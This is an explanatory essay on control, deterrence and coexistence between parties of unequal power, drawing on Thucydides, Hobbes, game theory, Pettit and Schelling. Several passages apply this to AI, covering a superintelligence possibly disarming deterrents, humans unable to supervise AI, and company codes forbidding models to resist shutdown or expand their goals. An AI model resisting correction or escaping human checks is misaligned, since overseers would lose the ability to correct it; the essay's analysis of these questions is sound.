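# Control, deterrence and coexistence between agents of unequal power

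## The problem of unequal power and the terms needed to discuss it

Scholars of political theory, economics and international relations study how agents of very unequal power interact. The agents may be people, firms, states or species, and in recent work they include humans and AI systems. The stronger party can harm, outproduce or outmanoeuvre the weaker party far more than the weaker party can do the same to it. A large gap of this kind is called a capability asymmetry. Much of the literature is about whether anything except its own goodwill restrains a stronger party that would win any open conflict.

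Discussions of unequal power usually start with the Melian dialogue in Thucydides's *The Peloponnesian War*. It describes talks in 416 BC between envoys from Athens, the leading naval power of Greece, and the rulers of Melos, a small island city. Melos was a colony of Sparta, Athens's rival, but had stayed neutral until Athenian forces plundered its land. The Athenians had now arrived with 38 ships and about 3,400 soldiers. Melos could become a tribute-paying ally and keep its territory, or fight and face destruction.

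The Athenian envoys refused to discuss whether it was just to demand that Melos submit. They said that questions of right arise only between equals in strength, and that elsewhere "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". So the Melians appealed to Athenian interest. They argued that any city may one day need to appeal to fairness, and that Athens would face the heaviest vengeance if it fell. The Athenians were willing to take that risk. The Melians then offered to remain neutral. The envoys replied that friendship with a free Melos would harm Athens more than Melian hostility, because Athens's subjects would see it as weakness. The Melians objected that the remaining neutral cities would expect to be attacked next and turn against Athens. The envoys thought the mainland cities would be slow to act. They worried more about independent islanders and restless subjects,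 which gave them another reason to take Melos.

That left the Melians to rely on allies, luck and the gods. They expected Sparta to come, out of shame and because it would lose its friends' trust if it abandoned a colony. The Athenians answered that Spartans avoid danger where they can and were unlikely to cross a sea that Athens controlled. The Melians still refused to give up the freedom of their seven-hundred-year-old city. During the siege they twice captured part of the Athenian lines, and Athens had to send reinforcements, but no Spartan army came. That winter, after treachery inside the city, Melos surrendered. The Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children into slavery and settled five hundred colonists on the island.

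Thucydides wrote the exchange as a drama, so it is more useful for its arguments than as evidence of what anyone said. The envoys argued that the consequences the Melians could point to were too small or too unlikely to restrain Athens, not that consequences could never do so. They were right about Sparta. If Melos had had a strong fleet, or an ally already at sea, the envoys might have answered differently.

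*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a modern form of the worry, which is how other governments might react if the United States alone acquired AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. They might fear that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way through every form of power and to keep that position indefinitely. In the paper, "trampling" means the worst use of this advantage, against another country's survival.

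### Hobbes and rough equality

Thomas Hobbes, by contrast, argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that nature makes people nearly equal, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He thought people's minds were even more equal than their bodies, because prudence is only experience, and equal time gives people equal amounts of it.

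Hobbes derived both war and peace from this equality. Two people who want the same thing can each hope to get it, so each has reason to fear the other and to strike first. But nobody, however strong or wise, can stay safe for long in such a condition. It is therefore rational for each person to give up the right to take everything, provided that others do the same. On this account, restraint depends on each person being able to hurt every other and does not require goodwill.

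Hobbes also saw what would follow if the premise failed. In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of the book, he explained that people set up rulers by consent because no one could win universal rule by force. If there had been a man of "Power Irresistible", he would have had no reason not to rule everyone at his own discretion. Hobbes had God in mind, but David Hume later imagined humans in this position, living alongside a species too weak to resist them.

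Melos is a hard case for Hobbes's premise of rough equality. Hobbes argued that the weak can threaten the strong through alliances or plots. The Melians relied on an alliance to save their city, but it failed them, and the only plot in the story helped the besiegers. Rough equality is more plausible among individuals, who are all vulnerable while asleep, than between a small city and an empire.

### Three kinds of asymmetry

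"Power" in these arguments covers at least three abilities: to harm the other party, to do without that party, and to foresee and outplan what it does. These abilities often go together, but an agent can have any one without the others.

The power to harm is the most visible kind of power. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of economic models of conflict, separates it from motive. Military capabilities determine who would probably win a war, while preferences, such as how much each side minds the losses from fighting, determine what winning or losing is worth. A party that would lose may therefore be left alone if defeating it would do the winner more harm than the prize is worth.

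The power to do without the other is harder to see, because it depends on what else is available. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Emerson (1962) argued that power belongs to the relation between two parties rather than to either one, and that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants what A can provide, and falls as B finds it easier to get elsewhere. A home builder depends heavily on a bank if the builder badly wants the house and no one else will lend. If a second bank becomes willing to lend, the first has less power over the builder, even though the builder is no richer or stronger.

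*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) also distinguishes capability from independence, with examples from farming and biology. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. People had always been able to dispose of horses as they liked, but now they no longer needed them. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, lost most of their genes to the host cell's nucleus long ago. This put the host in control, but mitochondria persist because the host needs the work they do. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring a biochemical substitute.

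Better foresight gives an agent an advantage even when the weapons stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry imagines a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits at one of them. If both reason equally well, neither can outguess the other, because the pursuer can follow every step of the fugitive's reasoning. If the pursuer can predict the fugitive's choice, however, the fugitive loses every time. A gap in foresight also weakens Hobbes's equaliser, because a secret plot is useless against someone who sees it coming. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) considers an extreme gap, and suggests that humans speculating about whether a superintelligent AI could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them.

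Athens needed nothing that Melos produced, but it needed its own subjects to keep believing in its strength, so it could not tolerate a neutral Melos. A stronger party's dependence on others therefore does not always help the weaker party.

### Control, deterrence and coexistence

Each party to an unequal relation can pursue one of three aims towards the other, or some mixture of them.

Control means making the other party unable to act against one's wishes, whatever it wants. Deterrence means keeping the other party from an act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Coexistence is a lasting relationship in which each party keeps its own aims and some independence, and neither tries to subdue the other.

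Two ways of stopping soldiers from running away, both described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrate the difference between control and deterrence. In the encyclopedia's account, the Spanish commander Cortés burned his ships after landing in Mexico so that his men could not retreat even if they wanted to, which is a form of control. Most armies cannot make retreat impossible, so they deter it by shooting deserters, which makes running away at least as dangerous as standing and fighting. Deterrence works only on a soldier who believes the threat and minds dying. The Melians' final proposal was for coexistence. They asked to be friends to Athens and enemies to neither side, under a treaty that suited both Athens and Melos.

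### Terms from game theory

Game theory studies situations in which one party's best action depends on what it expects others to do. *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) defines a payoff, the theory's basic quantity, as a number for how desirable an outcome is to a player, "for whatever reason". The reason may be greed, honour or pity, so a model can include goodwill by letting one party's payoff rise with the other's welfare. Suppose, for illustration, that the Melians valued independence at 10, tributary status at 6 and destruction at 0. Players weigh uncertain outcomes by their probabilities, so fighting made sense only if the Melians put their chance of staying free above 60 percent.

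A dominant strategy gives a player a better payoff than any alternative, whatever the others do. An internet provider whose contracts cannot specify quality saves money by offering poor service, whether or not the customer signs. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Two firms that both own slow network equipment may be in a Nash equilibrium because neither gains by upgrading alone, though both would be better off if both upgraded.

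The prisoner's dilemma combines these ideas. Two suspects must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to stay silent or testify. Turocy and von Stengel's version has the following payoffs, with the row player's number first.

| | Other stays silent | Other testifies |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Testify** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other prisoner stays silent, a prisoner gets 3 by testifying and 2 by staying silent. If the other testifies, he gets 1 by testifying and 0 by staying silent. Testifying is therefore the dominant strategy for both, and they end with 1 each when they could have had 2 each by staying silent. Arms races often have this form. Each state prefers to arm no matter what its rival does, so both spend money on weapons that give neither an advantage.

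Scholars dispute whether Hobbes's war of all against all has this form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it does. Baliga and Sjöström disagree. They argue that most people in Hobbes's account would choose peace if they could be sure of their neighbours, and attack only because they cannot tell the peaceful from the wicked. Hobbes's emphasis on fear and lack of assurance favours the second reading. The difference matters in practice because reassurance can calm a frightened neighbour but won't dissuade someone who gains by attacking in any case.

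In a repeated game, the same players play many times, as when two shopkeepers on one street set prices every week. Repetition can make cooperation rational. With the payoffs above, a player who defects gains 1 in that round but loses 1 in every later round if the partner then stops cooperating for good. This reason to cooperate depends on the partner being able to punish defection, which a much weaker party may be unable to do.

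Bargaining has two benchmarks that are easy to confuse. The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails, and the no-interaction baseline is what each would have had if the two had never met. For the Melians, failure meant a siege. If they had a one in ten chance of surviving it as a free city, their disagreement point was worth 1 on the scale above, and their baseline was the full 10. The Athenian offer, worth 6, lay between the two. As Mohseni stresses, bargaining guarantees a party only its disagreement point, so a deal can be peaceful and acceptable to both sides and still leave the weaker one worse off than if it had never met the stronger. The bargaining range is the set of terms that both sides prefer to fighting, and it may not reach the weaker side's baseline.

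Leverage is what a party can withhold from the other, or the losses it can impose, and it can change the terms of an agreement. A sole supplier can stop deliveries, and a besieged city can prolong the siege. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party keeps it, without an outside enforcer, because it is better off doing so. For example, two states that both prefer their present border to a war over it need no court to uphold the border.

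Commitment means binding oneself in advance to a course of action. In another of Turocy and von Stengel's examples, customers refuse to sign with an internet provider because they expect poor service, and each side gets a payoff of 1. If the provider can first give up the option to cheat by visibly committing to high quality, customers sign and both payoffs rise to 2.

When no such binding is possible, the parties may face a commitment problem, in which a deal that both would prefer fails because one side will later have reason to break it. Baliga and Sjöström describe a weak government that promises rebels a permanent share of the country's wealth. If the rebels expect the government to grow stronger and take the share back, they may fight now, although both sides would do better if the promise held. The Melians had similar reason to doubt Athens, though they never mentioned it to the envoys.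 Once Melos had submitted, little would have stopped Athens from raising the tribute.

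## Control as a goal

A party that controls another determines what the other can do, so it need not care what the other wants. After Cortés destroyed their ships, his soldiers had no way home, even if they hated the campaign. A test that distinguishes control from other kinds of power is whether it would hold if the weaker party's wishes changed. If the weaker party could then do what the stronger party objects to, the stronger party never had control.

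Deterrence fails this test because a deterred state could still invade, and might do so under a new ruler who cared less about losses. A state without an army could not invade, whoever ruled it.

Influence also leaves the decision with the other party. In *Political Survival and Sovereignty in International Relations*, a study of how great powers come to rule weaker states, Savage uses "hierarchy" only for a "persistent and regularized relationship of control", which excludes a client state that merely defers to its patron on some matters.

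Authority also differs from control, because it is a right to command that comes with a duty to obey. A police officer has authority over a driver who speeds away, even though the officer does not control the car. A kidnapper controls the victim but has no right to command. Rulers want authority partly because people who accept a command need less forcing.

Control can also cover some matters and not others. Savage places relations between states on a scale from anarchy, where each state decides everything for itself, to military occupation and formal empire, where the subordinate state decides little or nothing. Informal empire lies between them, where the weaker state keeps its legal sovereignty while an outsider runs part of its affairs. The Ottoman Administration of Public Debt, in effect a European agency inside the Ottoman state, at one point controlled about 27 percent of Ottoman revenue.

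### Incapacitation, supervision and dependence

A controller can take away the other party's means of acting, watch it and stop unwanted acts, or hold something it needs in order to act.

Incapacitation takes away the other party's means of acting. Prisons, fences and disarmament all work this way. The controller does not have to know what the other party intends, provided it has found every means that matters. However, incapacitation can also prevent harmless activity, as when imprisoning a thief to stop him from stealing also keeps him from holding a job.

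A supervised agent keeps the means to act. A bank that requires a manager's signature on large payments can let a clerk do everything else alone. The supervisor has to see an act in time, understand it and be able to stop it. An inspector who discovers thefts a month later and punishes the thief is practising deterrence, because it is too late to stop the thefts.

Dependence gives the stronger party control when the weaker party cannot act at all without a continuing supply of something. An army that runs on a patron's fuel cannot march without the patron's consent. If the army has fuel of its own and risks only losing next year's aid, the patron can deter it but does not control it.

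Real cases often mix control and deterrence. In the early 1990s, a coalition of warlords and militia leaders installed Eduard Shevardnadze in power in Georgia, and he soon faced an uprising by supporters of the previous president. As Savage recounts, Russia offered him military help. In return, he let Russia station forces in Georgia, brought Georgia into the Commonwealth of Independent States and accepted more Russian influence over his government. Russian forces helped him defeat the rebels, but Russia kept supporting separatists in two other regions. Much of Russia's influence over Shevardnadze was deterrence, because he could still have defied Russia on many questions, at some risk to his rule.

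The methods also fail in different ways. A disarmed party may rebuild, or use a weapon the controller overlooked. A supervised party may act too fast for its supervisor, or in ways the supervisor does not understand. A dependent party may find another supplier, as when Emerson's home builder finds a second bank.

### What control costs the controller

Monitoring is the most obvious cost. Guards and inspectors need pay, and someone has to watch them too.

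The controller also loses the other party's initiative. People who may only follow orders contribute nothing the controller hasn't thought of. A labourer who notices blight in the next field has no reason to report it, and perhaps no permission to leave the row to do so. Great powers have often avoided part of this loss by leaving local rulers in place with some freedom to govern.

Resistance can be the greatest burden on a controller. According to Savage, great powers rule peacefully where people accept their authority and often turn to coercion where people reject it. European powers sent thousands of soldiers to China to defeat the Boxer Rebellion. In Egypt, informal empire met resistance and broke down, and Britain eventually invaded and set up a colonial government. Informal empire was more stable in the Ottoman Empire and China, where it had local support. Savage finds that local leaders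 are most willing to surrender sovereignty where political office brings them the most income. A controller can therefore reduce resistance by giving some people on the weaker side benefits they would not want to lose.

A controller that takes everything has the opposite problem. Slaves who expect to be worked to death risk little by revolting, because their master has no worse punishment to threaten. Deterrence can no longer make up for gaps in control, so the locks and guards have to be nearly perfect.

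An example with invented numbers compares these costs with the gains from trade. A weaker party, left free, produces goods worth 100 a year, and trade brings the stronger party 40 of that. Under control, the weaker party produces only 60 because it stops using its initiative. The controller takes all 60 but spends 10 on the weaker party's upkeep and 10 on guards. Each year there is also a one in twenty chance of a revolt that would cost the controller 200, an expected loss of 10. Control therefore brings in 30 a year, compared with 40 from trade, so trade is the better choice.

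The stronger party gains less from control than from trade when *Q − k − m − pL < T*. Here *Q* is output under control, *k* and *m* are the resources spent on upkeep and monitoring, *p* is the chance of a revolt, *L* is the loss a revolt would cause, and *T* is the stronger party's gain from trade. Changing these values can reverse the result.

| | Output under control | Upkeep | Guards | Expected loss from revolt | Gain from control | Gain from trade |
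|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Work that needs initiative** | 60 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **Same work, but watching is free and revolt is hopeless** | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| **Routine work** | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 40 |

As the gap in capability between the parties grows, they move towards the middle row. If the stronger party can monitor everything without using resources and is certain to defeat any revolt, the only remaining disadvantage of control is the lost initiative, which is not enough here to rule control out.

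Even in that row, both sides could do better than control. Under control the weaker party gets only its upkeep of 10, so any trade that gives the stronger party between 50 and 90 leaves both better off. The weaker party could offer 60, but if left free it may later grow strong enough to stop honoring the deal, which is a commitment problem. The possibility of control also affects the terms of trade when nobody imposes it, because a stronger party that could get 50 by force has no reason to settle for 40.

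This assumes that the stronger party wants what the weaker one produces. If it wants only the land, or only to be safe from attack, the gain from trade may be close to zero, and the alternative to control is to leave the weaker party alone.

### When the less capable party holds control

The less capable party sometimes has control over the more capable one. Patients decide whether surgeons may operate, and shareholders can dismiss a manager who knows the business far better than they do. A machine's owner can switch it off even if it outperforms any person at its task. Economists call the party that delegates a task the "principal" and the party that acts on its behalf the "agent". A principal-agent problem arises when the agent's goals differ from the principal's and the principal cannot observe everything the agent knows or does.

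*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) splits this problem into alignment and capability. Alignment measures how similar the two parties' preferences are, from 0 for opposite to 1 for identical. It equals 1 minus half the distance between the parties' payoffs, after both are put on a common scale. Capability measures how well an agent pursues its own preferences, given what everyone else does. If an agent's worst choice would bring it 0 and its best 10, and it gets 8, its capability is 0.8.

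An agent can score high on capability and low on alignment, or the reverse. More capability therefore helps the principal only if the agent is aligned well enough. For example, a skilled manager who wants to steal from the firm will do more damage than an unskilled one.

Sourbut and colleagues use "control" more broadly than the definition above. They count any failure of an agent to act in line with its principal's preferences as a control problem, so an agent that obeys because it happens to agree presents no problem. Even perfect control in this sense can lead to bad outcomes when several principals have agents. For example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway with a payoff of 6 and a beach road with a payoff of 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. If the passengers' payoffs match the cars', the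 motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars took different roads, the passengers would average 4. Sourbut and colleagues prove that losses of this kind can be arbitrarily large.

A less capable principal keeps control through some other kind of advantage. Shareholders can go to court, and the owner of a machine may hold its only power supply. A principal may also be able to check work it could not do itself. A town that cannot design a bridge can still see whether the bridge carries traffic. Many of the measures principals rely on are not strictly control, such as the threat of dismissal, which is deterrence, and bonuses, which change what the agent wants. Requiring the principal's signature on bank withdrawals is control, because it would stop even an agent determined to steal.

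The principal can lose these advantages. An agent who has saved enough money no longer fears dismissal, and courts protect the principal only while the agent is weaker than the courts. On Emerson's account of dependence, the principal also loses power as the agent's work improves, because the agent becomes harder to replace. The work also becomes harder to check as it grows more complex. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro (2026) quotes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. They would then depend on systems they could not supervise, even if they still had the legal right to give orders.

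Several AI companies endorsed human control as a goal in 2026. In September Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. The code makes AI always subordinate to people and forbids models to expand the goals their operators set (Gibson, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, 2026). Models must also never resist correction or shutdown, and Microsoft rejects the idea that they might have rights (Reuters, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026). In November Axios reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should (Mills, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, 2026). Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke out against such a handover. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd"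 to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro reported that Amodei said AI should answer to democratic processes, and that he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task such as designing a drug. Anthropic told Axios that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. This training aims at alignment, whereas control in the strict sense would have to hold even if the training failed.

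### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit objects to one party having unchecked power over another, even if the powerful party is kind. He belongs to the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and holds that a free person has no master. In an interview with Persuasion, an online magazine, he illustrated the idea with a slave whose master is kindly and gentle. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) gives a recent version of the argument, which is roughly as follows.

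1. A person is free in a choice only if she can choose as she wishes, whatever anyone else wants her to do.
2. If someone else can interfere in the choice at will, she can choose as she wishes only while he is willing to let her.
3. A kindly master is willing to let his slave choose, but his kindness does not take away his power to interfere.
4. His slave therefore chooses only by his permission, and is not free.

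Pettit calls this condition domination. Interference, in his sense, includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these, so it covers control, deterrence and deception. An employer who could fire a worker for speaking out dominates that worker even while letting him say whatever he likes. A stronger party that trades with a weaker one but could enslave it at any time also dominates it.

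For Pettit, domination is clearly objectionable only when it affects a person's basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. He also assumes that it matters only when its victims are natural persons. On this view, Athens's power over Melos was bad because of what it meant for individual Melians, and the argument gives no reason to object to controlling a machine.

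The philosopher Niko Kolodny, to whom Pettit is replying, thinks the argument makes too much of mere possibilities. Any group of people could in principle band together against someone. If that is enough for domination, everyone is dominated all the time, and no law could help. Pettit answers that a possible group is not yet an agent with power over anyone. Hostile racists who fill a café dominate a visitor only if each knows the others would back him up. A master, by contrast, already exists and knows what he can do.

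Kolodny objects instead to subordination, meaning ranking below another person. Subordination requires that the stronger party use or endorse its power, or that the weaker party submit to it. Pettit tests this view on Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If subordination were the whole problem, Torvald could solve it with enough goodwill, without any change in the law. Pettit thinks this view gives the law too small a role.

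The disagreement is about the first premise. Pettit separates two reasons to worry about a master. The master may turn cruel, and he has the power to be cruel even if he never uses it. The example of the kindly master involves both worries, because real masters change their minds, and when they die their heirs may be worse. Isolating the second worry requires imagining a master who is certain to stay kind. Pettit would still object to him, but someone who cares only about how the slave's life goes would find little to object to. They would usually agree in practice, since no weaker party can be certain of a stronger one's kindness.

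### What accountability would have to add

Parents and trustees are harder cases for Pettit. Parents interfere in their children's choices every day, and few people think good parents wrong their children by having the power to do so. A trustee manages money for someone else's benefit, often without asking that person how to invest it.

Part of the answer is that Pettit defines the power he objects to as unchecked. A trustee has to use the money for the beneficiary and keep accounts, and a court can remove one who does not. Parents have more latitude, but a court can take a child away from abusive parents, and parental authority ends when the child grows up. The kindly master can use his slave for his own purposes for life, and no court will hear the slave's complaint.

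No court reviews most of what parents decide, and a small child could not bring a complaint. Children depend mainly on their parents' love, which gives them much of the protection that checks cannot. We also accept parental power because children cannot yet decide well for themselves. That justification is dangerous between adults of unequal power, because a sufficiently capable party could say the same of anyone weaker.

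Pettit's standard for protection from the strong is the "eyeball test", which requires that people be able to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. It does not require complete protection. Social norms, or the prospect of ostracism, may be enough to restrain a rich neighbour. Where they are not, the law has to do so, and the state that enforces it is far stronger than any citizen.

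Kolodny suggests conditions under which officials would not subordinate citizens. For example, officials would act only for impersonal reasons, live under their own rules and answer to citizens who all have equal influence. Pettit points out that these can be read as conditions a constitution forces on officials or as conditions officials simply choose to meet. In the second case, citizens still rely on kindly masters. He wants citizens to constrain the state together, in a way that protects each of them.

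A stronger party is accountable, then, only if the weaker party, or someone acting for it, can learn what the stronger is doing and stop or reverse it. The stronger party must also be unable to abolish the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. A trustee meets this second condition because it cannot abolish the court. Athens had no court above it, and the one ally Melos counted on never came. If a party is stronger than all the others combined, nobody can hold it to account, and its promises of restraint depend entirely on its goodwill. If no party is that strong, weaker parties may be able to supply the check themselves by ensuring that a stronger party would lose more than it gained by interfering.

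## Deterrence as a goal

A party that cannot control another can still try to deter it by changing what the other expects to gain or lose. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling used prisons to show the difference between force and threats. A prison meant to confine criminals succeeds by holding many of them, while one meant to frighten people out of crime succeeds when it needs to hold few.

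### Defence, denial and compellence

Defence means stopping an attack by force, so it can work regardless of what the attacker wants or understands. Deterrence depends on a threat, so it needs an opponent that has something to lose, understands the threat and controls its own actions. A weapon can be useful for one but not the other. In Schelling's example, American nuclear retaliation could have killed a hundred million people in the Soviet Union but could not have stopped a Soviet attack that had already begun.

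Defences can also deter, if they persuade an attacker that an attack would probably fail. This is called deterrence by denial, and it is how a strong safe deters thieves. Deterrence by punishment leaves the prize within reach but adds a penalty for taking it, such as a prison sentence for theft.

Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, proposed the word "compellence" for threats meant to make someone act rather than refrain. In 1945 French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, against Allied plans, and France meant to annex it. President Truman told the French leader, Charles de Gaulle, that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The army depended on those supplies, and the threat worked.

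Compellence is usually harder than deterrence. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, and the other party complies by doing nothing, whereas a compellent threat needs a deadline and a clear statement of how much is enough. Often the punishment has to start at once and continue until the other party gives in. For example, a driver who parks across a road leaves other drivers to decide whether to crash into him. To make him move by threatening to ram his car, another driver would have to drive at him too fast to stop. A weaker party can therefore use threats to keep what it has more easily than to recover what it has lost.

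### The condition for deterrence

Let *G* be what an act is worth to the party considering it, *H* the harm that the other side threatens in return, and *q* the chance that the other side carries out the threat. The threat deters when *qH > G*.

Suppose that seizing a province is worth 20 to the stronger party. The weaker party threatens harm of 30, and there is a 0.8 chance that it will act on the threat. The expected harm is 24, so an attack would lose 4 on average and the threat deters. If oil is then found in the province and its value rises to 50, an attack would gain 26 on average. Making the threat more credible would not be enough to deter it, because even certain retaliation would do only 30 in harm. The weaker party could find a way to do more than twice as much harm, or it could improve its defences. If better defences cut the attacker's chance of taking the province to 40 percent,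 an attack would win only 20 on average, which is less than the expected harm of 24, so the original threat would deter again.

*Game Theory and Experimental Research* (Schelling, 1980) and the chapters after it in *The Strategy of Conflict* use a slightly different condition, in which punishment also takes away the offender's gain. The offender then keeps *G* only with probability 1 − *q*, and the threat deters when *qH > (1 − q)G*. With the province worth 50, *qH* is 24 and *(1 − q)G* is 10, so the threat succeeds. The difference matters when the prize is growing, because a threat to burn the oil wells gets stronger as the oil becomes more valuable, while a threat to bomb the attacker's harbour does not.

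All these quantities are the potential attacker's estimates. Schelling took an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist walks past the London police with explosives in his pocket. They leave him alone because they believe he would blow himself up along with them, and this belief would deter them even if it were false.

Great strength does not guarantee deterrence either. According to *Deterring the Weak* (2012), a study from the French international relations institute Ifri, strong states often fail to deter vastly weaker ones, and not because the weak misjudge the military balance. The weaker party may want what is in dispute very badly, or doubt that the stronger one will think punishment worth the trouble.

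### Why the weaker party need not be able to win

Deterrence does not depend on who would win a war. Schelling distinguished military strength from what he called the power to hurt. Opposing armies can cancel each other out, but one side's suffering does not reduce the other's, so a party that is certain to lose can still deter. Western governments stayed out when Soviet forces crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956. In Schelling's view, the Soviet Union was strong enough to make Hungary not worth the risk, "no matter who might get hurt worse", even though Western governments did not think it was the stronger side.

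For most of history, armies had to defeat the enemy's forces before they could do much harm to the enemy's people. Melos could kill some of its besiegers but could not reach Athens. Fighters who lived among the people they attacked were an exception. For example, Jewish fighters in Palestine in the late 1940s could not expel the British but could cause enough pain and fear to affect British decisions. Long-range nuclear weapons made it possible to devastate a country without first defeating its army.

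The French general Pierre Gallois argued that a smaller nuclear power needs a force only as large as the country's value to an aggressor requires, an idea called proportional deterrence. Air & Space Forces Association's *De Gaulle's Force de Dissuasion* (1964) explained that the Soviet Union might accept twenty million deaths and the loss of a third of its industry to annihilate the United States, but would hardly accept such losses to destroy France. France therefore planned to aim at Soviet cities, with bombs about three times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Gallois thought that if Hungary had been able to inflict just three times the destruction of Hiroshima in 1956, Moscow would probably have negotiated. Nobody can test that guess, and it assumes that the Soviet Union could not have destroyed Hungary's bombs first.

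President de Gaulle adopted the principle and said in 1963 that "deterrence is proportional to the stake" (Fried, 2026, *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine*). Gallois had wanted a French force partly because he doubted that the United States would risk its own cities for France. France's neighbours now have similar grounds to doubt France. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced the first increase in French warheads since 1992 and gave them a larger part in protecting Europe, but France still refuses any binding commitment to use them to defend its allies. More warheads increase the harm that France can threaten, but they do much less to make the threat credible if Russia thinks that no French president would risk Paris to defend Warsaw.

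### Threats that would be suicidal to carry out

Even a threat to retaliate for an attack on France itself may not be believed. Once an attack has begun, bombing Moscow would not undo it, and the Soviet reply could destroy what remained of France. A president who cared about the survivors would have good reason not to retaliate. If the Soviet leaders foresaw this, they would set *q* near zero, and no amount of threatened harm could make up for that. Gallois recognised the general point, treating the credibility of a force as the product of its military means and the country's will to use them, so that it is zero if either is zero.

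The objection is strongest when a country makes threats on behalf of others. Schelling observed that people readily believe a nation will defend its homeland, even when it has no hope of winning. When Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had calculated whether fighting would be worthwhile. But a nuclear attack leaves less time for defiance to build than an invasion does, and its victims might still prefer surrender to annihilation.

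Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, listed four ways to make a threat believable. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, or stake something that it will forfeit if it backs down. It can also make the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do, or be or appear irrational. Some French commentators wanted to bind their country with a law putting its nuclear force beyond civilian control. That might have made retaliation more credible, but it would have left nobody able to stop it after a false alarm.

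Schelling's answer was a "threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener does something that could lead to disaster whether or not anyone chooses it, and lets the other side end the danger by complying. A passenger who threatens to capsize a boat unless his companion rows is not very convincing, but if he starts rocking the boat, even a companion who is sure that neither of them wants to drown has a reason to row.

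Schelling applied this to a hypothetical small European nuclear power that orders Soviet troops out of Hungary. Moscow ignores the order because the country cannot convincingly commit itself to a suicidal threat. The country then sends one missile a day over the Soviet Union, carrying a nuclear warhead and a random device that may detonate it. Any of these missiles could start a war that neither side wants. The story was his analogy for less fantastic moves, such as sending troops into a disputed area, where a clash could get out of hand. He compared the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery towards the edge, where a person may fall despite trying not to.

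Suppose that the weaker party values its independence at 100 and would lose 1,000 in an all-out war. It would never choose such a war to stay independent, but it might well accept a 3 percent risk of one, which has an expected loss of only 30. If the stronger party would also lose 1,000 in a war, the same risk is enough to deter an attack worth 20 to it. If the stronger party would lose only 150, however, the risk would have to be above 13 percent. The weaker party's expected loss would then be more than 130, so it would do better to give in. Leaving something to chance can make a threat credible, but it cannot help a party that has far more to lose than its opponent.

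A smaller threat also does less damage if deterrence fails. In one of Schelling's models, the threatener gets 1 if the other side complies and 0 if it defies the threat and goes unpunished. Suppose the threatener gets −20 if it punishes defiance, and the chance of defiance is one in ten whatever the threat, perhaps because the message never arrives. Threatening certain punishment gives the threatener an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so making no threat would be better. Threatening a one in four chance of punishment gives it 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.25 × 20 = 0.4. If the other side gains 1 from unpunished defiance and loses 4 when punished, it still does better to comply, because defiance gives it an average of −0.25.

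### Assurance and marginal deterrence

Deterrence also requires assurance, which means convincing the other party that it will avoid the threatened harm if it complies. "One more step and I shoot" deters only someone who believes that stopping will save him. Schelling found that vague warnings of his anger lost their effect on his children once one of them pointed out that he was already angry.

The condition can also include assurance. If *a* is the chance that the harm comes even when the party holds back, attacking raises the chance of harm by only *q − a*, and the threat deters when *(q − a)H > G*. In the first example above, the stronger party faced a 0.8 chance of harm if it attacked. If it also sees a 0.2 chance that the weaker party will harm it anyway, the expected harm added by attacking falls from 24 to 18. This is less than the 20 it would gain, so the threat no longer deters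 it, even though the weaker party has the same weapons as before.

Making a threat more frightening can backfire if it makes the threatener look bent on attack. A party so strong that it has no need to keep its word will find it especially hard to assure the other side that it won't attack anyway. Deterrent threats have an advantage over compellent demands because each quiet year gives the other side more evidence that restraint is safe. A demand to move back a mile has no such record behind it, and the other side may expect a demand for a second mile.

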